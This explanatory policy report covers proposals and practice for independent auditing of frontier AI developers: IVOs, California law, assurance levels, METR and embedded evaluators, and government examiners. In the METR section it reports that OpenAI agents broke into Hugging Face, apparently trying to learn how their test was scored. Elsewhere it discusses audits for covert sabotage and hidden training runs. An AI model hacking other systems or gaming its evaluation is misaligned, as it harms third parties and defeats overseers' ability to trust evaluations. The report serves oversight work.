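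The 72 hours start when the IVO makes its determination, so an IVO that took two weeks to decide would still be on time. If an IVO found the hypothetical developer's safeguards inadequate but saw no imminent risk, the Secretary could not issue an emergency order. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for developers that break its rules on IVOs, but the Office of Rep. Trahan does not say whether an unfavorable assessment would be a violation. If it isn't, a developer could pay for a critical assessment and carry on as before.

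### Overriding state law, and what OpenAI supports

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed this clause at the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could keep general laws, protections for minors, rules for businesses that deploy AI, and rules on what their own agencies buy.

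The override could reduce scrutiny of some companies. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $900 million in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit in Illinois from 2028, but its spending would be too low to require one under the federal bill.

The sponsors are now changing this part. On November 19 Trahan's office released a revised summary that would preserve more protective state laws and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, and he is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing. The sponsors had not released the full revised text as of November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*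 (2026).

In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, backed the bill's requirement that an independent organization assess whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. A spokesperson told CBS News that OpenAI had not endorsed the whole bill. This was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment, and the requirement it backed is more demanding than checking whether developers keep their own promises.

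The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is not yet clear what their AI legislation will look like.

### California's voluntary version

California enacted the IVO model first, but in a much weaker form. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, became law on September 9, 2026. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide how an auditor can become an IVO and on what grounds it could lose that status. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has designated for its expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods to measure them.

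An applicant must show its qualifications and propose the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it would use. The agency therefore sees the methods before it designates the IVO, but it doesn't have to prescribe them. It must consider at least four things:

- whether the applicant can assess the risks of a system in operation
- whether it has staff with enough technical expertise
- how it manages conflicts of interest
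- whether it is independent of the companies it assesses

IVOs may accept market-rate fees from those companies, but not fees that depend on the result. The agency must review its criteria regularly and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

No developer has to hire an IVO. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

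Earlier drafts of SB 813 offered developers far more legal protection. The first version to address AI had the attorney general designate "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify models as safe. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, certification would have been an affirmative defense, meaning that a developer could defeat the claim by proving that its model was certified at the time. Legislators then reduced this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. They dropped the presumption when they moved the job of choosing the organizations, by then called IVOs, to a proposed state commission.

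Suppose the hypothetical developer had a certificate, and one of its three late-tested models broke into a hospital's computers. Under the first AI draft, the certificate would have defeated the hospital's lawsuit. Under the next version, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, and the hospital would have had to prove otherwise, perhaps with the logs that showed the early uses. Under the final law, the court can decide how much weight to give the audit in light of the logs.

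The final version of SB 813 is fairer to the hospital, but it gives companies much less reason to volunteer. Fathom's model relies on companies opting in partly for legal clarity, and the bill now provides very little of that.

Legislators also removed much of the government's role in setting standards. The June 2026 version of the bill would have had the commission write minimum standards for complying with state law and "advanced" standards for developers that go further. The advanced standards would have covered whether a system's risk was appropriate given its purpose, its foreseeable misuse, the people it affects, and the severity and likelihood of harm. This is vaguer than the FRONTIER Act's benchmark, but it would have made the IVO consider who might get hurt. The final law has no commission. Under it, California will decide who is qualified to judge AI risk, but the state has not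 yet set a required level of safety.

### The executive order and what came of it

Governor Gavin Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18, nine days after SB 813 became law. The order requires the agency to publish the application requirements and criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, eight months before SB 813's deadline.

The deadline for the separate registry of AI auditors is December 1, 2027, and the May date applies only to IVOs. The order never mentions a registry and cites only section 11549.82 of the Government Code. That section is in AB 1405's chapter on AI auditors, which starts at section 11549.80 in an early draft, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1405* (2025). Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* also links the December date to the registry.

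Newsom also asked for recommendations by November 16 on four possible changes to state law:

- placing IVOs inside large developers' labs for periodic audits and evaluations
- requiring independent verification of developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" that can shut down a frontier model, with an IVO checking that it works
- adding more loss-of-control incidents to the list that developers must report

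*Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), the California governor's press release for the order, says at one point that third parties might write the companies' safety plans, but the order itself asks only about verifying them. The difference matters because an IVO that wrote a plan would later judge its own work.

The agency delivered its recommendations on time in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report dated November 16 that Newsom announced two days later. The report's plan would replace the voluntary system with a mandatory one. The state would set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests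 and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu Agency. This division of labor is closer to Fathom's than SB 813's is, except that participation would be mandatory.

In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode in favor of the plan, Wiblin says that developers would have to prove that they comply, and that a court could stop a company that can't from developing further models. This burden of proof could matter more than the choice of tests, because a developer that disagrees with an IVO about a risk nobody can measure well would lose the argument by default. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

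None of this is law. The legislature returns on December 7, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin points out that an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. An urgency measure could take effect immediately but would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A special session could also bring the date forward.

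### Would IVOs compete by being lenient?

Fathom wants IVOs to compete. Competition usually makes businesses more attentive to their customers, and an IVO's customers are the companies it judges. A developer that can choose between a strict IVO and a relaxed one has an obvious reason to pick the relaxed one. Few companies would be large enough to need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act. If there were five, an IVO that worked for all of them could lose a fifth of its clients by annoying one.

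Auditors already feel some of this. Rif Saurous of METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. (A later section takes up the evidence on auditors paid by those they audit.)

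The freedom to choose their own methods makes IVOs attractive, but it also makes leniency hard to spot. If every IVO had to use the same 50 exercises, a regulator could compare their scores. When each chooses its own methods, a lenient IVO can defend an easy test as a professional judgment, and may sincerely believe it is one.

Supporters of licensing can reply that the state can revoke a license. SB 813 requires the agency to write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. The procedures must take into account failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that calls the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence into question. An IVO has a good reason to refuse a client who wants a dishonest report if it could lose its whole business for writing one.

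This works well against fraud and hidden payments, which leave evidence. It works less well against an IVO that is too lenient, because catastrophes should be rare even when an IVO judges risk badly. If a lenient IVO approves a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of no catastrophe in five years is 0.99^5, or about 95%. The IVO would very likely keep a clean record, and a regulator that waited for a catastrophe before suspending it would act only after the harm the license was meant to prevent.

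A regulator would therefore have to check the IVOs' work directly, for instance by having two of them assess the same model and explain any difference in their results. The unredacted findings in the California plan would help. The plan also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies, which would prevent developers from choosing a lenient one.

A regulator that suspends an IVO also needs another to replace it. Wiblin says there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every lab in depth, so suspending one of a handful of IVOs might leave a very large developer with nobody to assess it, as both the regulator and the IVO would know.

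## Examining the whole organization with deep access

An IVO can only judge the risks it knows about, and the developer controls most of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues argued in January 2026 that auditors therefore need deep, secure access to non-public information about a developer's systems, security, internal use of AI and decision-making. They also argued that no test of a model, however good, can show whether its developer is safe.

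### What a model test leaves out

An auditor can examine one part of a company correctly and then wrongly treat it as the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*. An auditor makes this error if they test only the public chatbot and miss a riskier internal tool or a poorly guarded copy of the model's weights. They can also make it after testing the right model.

One way is through *configuration drift*, where the model stays the same while the software around it changes. A developer might connect a new tool, loosen a filter or send some users' requests to a different model, and any of these could make misuse easier. Suppose a developer makes one such change a week, and each has a 5% chance of materially altering the risk. The chance that none has materially altered it after six months is 0.95^26, or about 26%. After a year it is about 7%, so an annual audit of this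 developer would usually be out of date before the next one.

Systems that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. A model might refuse a harmful request in a chat but help with the same project when other software splits it into dozens of innocent-looking steps. Conversely, strong controls can make a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe to use. The auditor therefore has to assess what the company's systems can do together under the controls actually in place.

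Testing the models alone would not reveal that the hypothetical developer ran three cyber tests late. An outsider could run a perfect cyber test on all 12 models and never learn that staff had given three of them tools too early, because the evidence is in the access logs. Information about governance also helps an auditor judge other evidence, since a safety memo deserves less trust if its writer's bonus depended on the launch date.

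Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider more kinds of harm than the Illinois law covers. They list deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of or tampering with AI systems and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. The Illinois law covers only catastrophic risks, so auditors working under it could ignore a chatbot that encouraged a few teenagers to hurt themselves.

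They checked their list against the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. The list covered every incident that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. This is some evidence that the list is complete, although a record of past incidents can't include a kind of harm that has never happened. They leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practice, because they want auditors to focus on harms that can be linked directly to a company's actions.

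Developers have usually invited outsiders to do much narrower assessments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add evidence to claims about safety. Brundage and colleagues welcome the initial best practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but found that assessors in 2025 still focused on technical systems, often just models. Few looked at how a company manages risk or whether its staff take safety seriously.

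A narrow assessment exposes fewer secrets, takes less time, and is easier for someone else to repeat. It is a sensible way to find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but not whether employees follow the rules for using the model.

### Four levels of assurance

Few audits will examine everything, so readers need to know how deeply the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. At each higher level, the auditor gets more access and takes less on trust.

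| Level | Access | Duration | Scope | What the auditor can detect | Does the auditor allow for deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Use of several versions of a model, a few internal documents, interviews with key staff | A few weeks to a few months | One system and the decisions about it | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | No. The auditor takes most company statements at face value |
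| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; computing and decision records; interviews across departments | Months at least | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | No. The auditor assumes the company is not actively deceiving them |
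| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages; authority to examine any process | Several years | The whole company | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Yes, but the auditor still assumes that the monitoring equipment works |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | Continuous | The whole company | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Yes, even by a company with great resources and a strong motive |

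An AAL-1 auditor would read the hypothetical developer's testing policy, interview a few people and probably accept the company's statement that all 12 tests came first. An AAL-2 auditor would compare samples of the test records and access logs, and could well find the early uses. But that auditor would probably miss a thirteenth model that the company had hidden, because they would assume the sampled records were representative.

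At AAL-3, continuous monitoring of the company's computers could reveal the training run that produced the thirteenth model. AAL-4 is for a company that would tamper with the monitoring. Brundage and colleagues based this level on arms-control treaty verification, and they suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

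They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, mainly because auditors can do it now and it provides better evidence than a company's self-assessment. They acknowledge that some other industries would not count such light work as an audit. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which might be, for example, those that had within the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best.

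The leading developers' systems are the newest, so people understand their risks least. Auditors therefore have more need to rely on direct evidence instead of the company's statements. In January, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be practical by the first half of 2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but were unsure of both dates.

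Some of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess AI developers' models. They know from experience what access an auditor needs, but their organizations could also get more work and influence if companies accepted deep audits.

### What METR could establish

METR has conducted several unusually deep reviews this year, on widely varying terms. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw *chains of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The developers also shared non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

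This review assessed companies instead of individual models. METR designed it to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model, so a developer could not avoid scrutiny by keeping a dangerous model for internal use.

In June METR (2026) went back to testing a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without guardrails, raw chains of thought and updated answers to a questionnaire from the pilot. METR worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its published account. METR rightly disclosed this condition at the top of the page, but the condition still gave OpenAI power over what outsiders could publish about the company.

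After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR staff members and a researcher from another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated. They first had only two days at OpenAI and were then invited back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They were trying to understand the agents' behavior and reasoning, which is a narrower task than auditing OpenAI.

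METR's August report says that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three researchers worked for six days, and to read everything, each would have had to get through about 3,900 items a day, or eight a minute for eight hours. They instead delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which by the researchers' own account have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers," as Mother Jones reported.

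The researchers could still estimate that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored, but this is less certain than the count because the researchers had to infer the motive. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, and that good methods were lacking for understanding what many AI agents working together are trying to do.

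METR spent 11 weeks assessing how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and its estimates of their progress, and let METR interview its researchers.

METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers remained in control. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it deserves much less weight than the benchmark scores.

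METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, so readers cannot check that evidence. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. This argument is reasonable, but a company that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence might make it too, and outsiders have to trust METR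 to tell the difference.

METR also used its access to review part of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that models as of July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reviewer can therefore agree that risk is low and still seriously doubt that a company has applied its own policy correctly.

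*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why such a threshold is hard to apply. Anthropic's policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as at least twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, not from more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, reads the public report as showing that Anthropic had already met it. The 1.9 estimate does not settle the matter, because its confidence interval includes two and its baseline is the rate before October 2025, when AI may already have been helping.

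METR's review of the risk report gives one judgment on the overall level of risk and one on the threshold, not a list of findings with severity ratings. METR's other reviews don't appear to have public severity ratings either, and no published follow-up appears to check whether a developer fixed a particular problem. Anthropic has promised a report on the speed of its progress and new safety measures. That may be useful, but the company would be reporting on itself.

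### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Unlike visiting reviewers, who have to know what to ask for, embedded evaluators might hear about a problem before anyone has written it down.

The two companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. By October 15, Anthropic had become more flexible, and it announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories,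 but METR can publicly challenge those redactions without revealing what was removed.

Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. It worries that details of the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But it says it will generally try to share them if there is a strong enough reason, after an internal review. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

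Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic also named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner, and a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

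OpenAI followed on November 16. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the pilots to its promise of independent assessments under the White House accord.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | An important limit |
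|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | Talks with staff are restricted |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for success | The first phase covers only this run; a broader assessment of monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
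| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce said its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, controls the wording of its report apart from the agreed restrictions, and will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also send its complete, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader follow-up assessment in early 2027.

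Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential. Such an explanation helps readers discount a conclusion that rests on little evidence, but it does not provide the missing evidence.

The rules about talking to employees could cause more trouble. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

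Suppose an engineer at the hypothetical developer told an embedded evaluator that teams often skipped the cyber test when they were busy. Under Apollo's terms, the evaluator could publish this only if the company formally confirmed it or the evaluator established it independently. That would protect the company from the publication of rumors. If the company refused to confirm the claim, the evaluator could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. But an engineer who could speak to the evaluator only with the company's knowledge might never mention the problem.

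In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The firings could have that effect even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

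In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator thezvi welcomed the pilots but pointed out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The pilots could all go well without anyone noticing a failure like the three late tests. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to what Brundage and colleagues have in mind, because METR may report on company practices. California is considering a law that would place IVOs inside large developers.

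### Cost, scarce experts, leaks and speed

Cost is probably the weakest objection to deep audits. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold of $500 million. If it cost five times as much, it would still be only 1%.

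The price of an audit doesn't include the time that a company's own researchers spend answering questions. A careful developer that paused for an audit could also fall behind a careless one that didn't. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary audits can put responsible companies at a disadvantage, which is why they want the whole industry to take part. They also expect automation to reduce some costs, although more thorough testing of more dangerous systems could cancel out the savings.

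Finding enough people is harder. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners backed by decades of established practice, and that six researchers would spend most of their capacity just keeping up with the documents.

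Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could bring in specialists from several organizations, including accounting and computer-security firms. They also suggest training academics to help with audits and letting people who recently left AI companies do narrow technical tasks. These are good ideas, but training takes time, and an accountant who can trace a missing approval may not be able to judge the quality of a safety test. For now, a small team would do better to examine a few important areas properly and list what it skipped than to claim it covered the whole company.

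Leaks are a serious danger because an auditor with deep access could expose trade secrets or help someone steal a model. When one company considers buying another, the two often limit the risk of leaks by using a "clean team," whose members can see confidential records but take no part in business decisions that the information could distort. AI auditors could work on monitored devices at the developer's offices, each seeing only part of the evidence. Software can also let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

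Even with these measures, an auditor who learns a clever training method at one company will remember it when visiting a competitor. But the METR assessment shows that a company can let an outsider see secrets without letting them publish those secrets, so the risk of leaks is a better reason for redacting reports than for refusing access. To make up for the redactions, Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, with enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should count the refusal against it.

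Even an auditor with plenty of money and staff would struggle to keep up with the speed of development. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, examining releases and incidents as they happen, and using software to monitor daily changes. Each favorable conclusion would state the model version and safeguards it covers, and would be downgraded automatically after a material change. But nobody has agreed on what counts as material. If every new filter setting counted, a conclusion might last only a week. Under a looser rule, it could stay in place after a dangerous change.

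METR's review shows how quickly a conclusion can become outdated. Its conclusion that catastrophic risk was low covered only Anthropic's July 15 models, and METR published it on November 5, just over 16 weeks later. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two more unreleased models, one in August or September and another in September or October, according to The Indian Express. METR's separate assessment of research speed did extend into October.

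## Who should do the checking and who should pay

An auditor of a frontier developer needs access to the company's secrets and the freedom to report what they find. Private auditors usually depend on the company for their fees, while government examiners depend on politicians for their budget. A company's own staff have the best access but the least freedom. Disagreements about who should audit AI developers are mostly about which of these weaknesses is easiest to accept.

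### Private auditors hired by the developer

Illinois and California leave the developer to hire and pay a private auditor. This has practical advantages. A private firm can recruit specialists as soon as it has clients, without waiting for a legislature to approve their salaries. If five more developers need audits next year, their fees will pay for the extra staff.

Private auditors can also change their methods quickly, which is part of the case for IVOs. The National Law Review argues that a requirement for effective controls and independent testing may remain useful much longer than detailed technical rules.

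An auditor paid by the developer it audits has a financial reason to avoid unfavorable findings. Suppose the developer pays $1 million a year, roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately deep audit to cost, and has a 90% chance of renewing the contract each year. Counting the current year, the contract would last an average of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 years, leaving about $9 million in future fees. If an unfavorable report cut this year's chance of renewal to 50%, the expected future fees would fall to $5 million. The auditor would lose $4 million in expected fees by being candid, even though no payment was conditional on the result.

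Auditors who work for free can have a similar problem. A nonprofit that wants to study unreleased models needs the company to invite it back, and its researchers may value that access more than a fee.

### Government examiners

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to do the checking itself, at least at first. ARI's blueprint for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover developers that have trained, or started training, a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Revenue would not matter, so a well-funded startup with no customers could face the same examiners as OpenAI.

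Under ARI's proposal, one federal team would test the models and another would examine the company's safety practices. The examiners would work much like the standing teams the Federal Reserve keeps to supervise the largest banks. ARI wants both teams because each can catch what the other misses. A test can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold without the company reacting, and an examination can show that the company never ran a test it had promised. An incident report or a whistleblower could also prompt an extra examination.

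The examiners would check whether the developer follows its own framework and whether that framework meets federal minimum standards. ARI would eventually let private firms help with the first check but never the second, because deciding what is adequate also shapes future rules. A private firm could therefore report that the hypothetical developer ran three cyber tests late, but only a government examiner could decide that a promise to test "as appropriate" falls below the federal minimum.

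Under ARI's plan, the government could also penalize a company for a serious failure, which a private auditor can only report. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development, internal use or release, or recall the model. Such an order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

ARI says there is no healthy market in IVOs today, so the government would start by doing every examination. Once an official certified that enough good IVOs existed for a type of risk, each developer would get two examinations for that risk, one by the government and one by an IVO of the developer's choice. In the last phase, IVOs would do both examinations, and the government would assign one of the two IVOs. The government would still do some examinations for every type of risk, partly to keep up its skills and partly to compare its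 own results with those of the IVOs.

This would be a lot of work. ARI lists five types of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

With five developers, the first phase would need 25 examinations in each cycle. The second would need 50, half of them by the government. ARI thinks the government can maintain the expertise but probably can't do enough examinations as developers and models multiply, which is a concession to supporters of private auditors.

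Government testing could also rely on outside researchers whom the developers don't pay. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) includes a proposal to use federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Universities or nonprofits typically run these centers. The centers' agreements with the government agencies that fund them restrict outside work, so a developer could not become a valued client.

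The proposal would change how the government carries out Executive Order 14409. Under the order, agencies develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models. If a model exceeds the threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the developer releases it to selected "trusted partners." The National Security Agency (NSA) helps develop the benchmarks, and its director alone decides which models exceed the threshold. If the NSA makes a technical mistake, nobody outside the process could catch it.

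Under the proposal, a research center would test the model in a secure computing environment and keep full logs. For each benchmark, it would report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. Including "undetermined" is sensible because it lets evaluators answer honestly when a test is inconclusive. The NSA director would still make the final decision, but would have the center's technical work to consider.

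The Federation of American Scientists suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the centers' first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. If the centers tested 20 models a year, the later figures would be $1 million to $2.5 million per model. The government can afford that, but the money would pay only for testing models, not for auditing companies, so the centers would miss the hypothetical developer's three late tests. Developers could also refuse to take part, because participation under the executive order is voluntary.

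The centers would be independent of developers but not of the Department of Defense, which sponsors them. That tie matters because the government has not always been open about how it judges AI models. According to the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, the Trump administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it. In June the administration had used export controls to force Anthropic to remove its Fable and Mythos models from public access. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI labs were unhappy about the secrecy.

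A smaller developer has good reason to object to secret tests, because it can't prepare for them or tell whether officials treated a larger competitor more gently. Some secrecy is justified, since a developer could train its model for a published cyber benchmark. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish its rules for choosing which models to test, handling disputes and imposing restrictions.

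ARI complains that the administration regularly blocks releases on unspecified criteria. Its blueprint would limit officials' discretion with published standards and court review. But the same regulator could both write the standards and judge whether developers meet them, the arrangement the research-center proposal criticizes at the NSA. Congress could divide these jobs among several agencies, but the blueprint would not require it.

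### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence starts with the company's own controls. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on September 29, 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits," under which each company will:

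1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models don't hack into other systems
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work
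4. have an independent committee of the board oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify

There are good reasons to start the checking inside the company. Its engineers can fix a faulty control the day they find it, while an annual auditor might not see it for months. The National Law Review says the board committee could be significant, because a company may have enormous financial incentives to release a model before staff have resolved its risks. Independent directors can overrule managers who want to launch. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology.

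For the hypothetical developer, the first layer might be software that blocks a model's access to tools until someone records a finished cyber test. The internal team would compare the test dates with the access logs, perhaps every month. The external auditor would repeat some of that work. The board committee would hear about the three late tests and ask when managers would fix the software.

The layers of checking help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the internal team and the external auditor each have a 30% chance of missing the late tests. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss them is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If the auditor relies on the internal team's spreadsheet, the chance stays at 30%. If both used a list that left out a thirteenth model, neither would find it or report it to the board committee.

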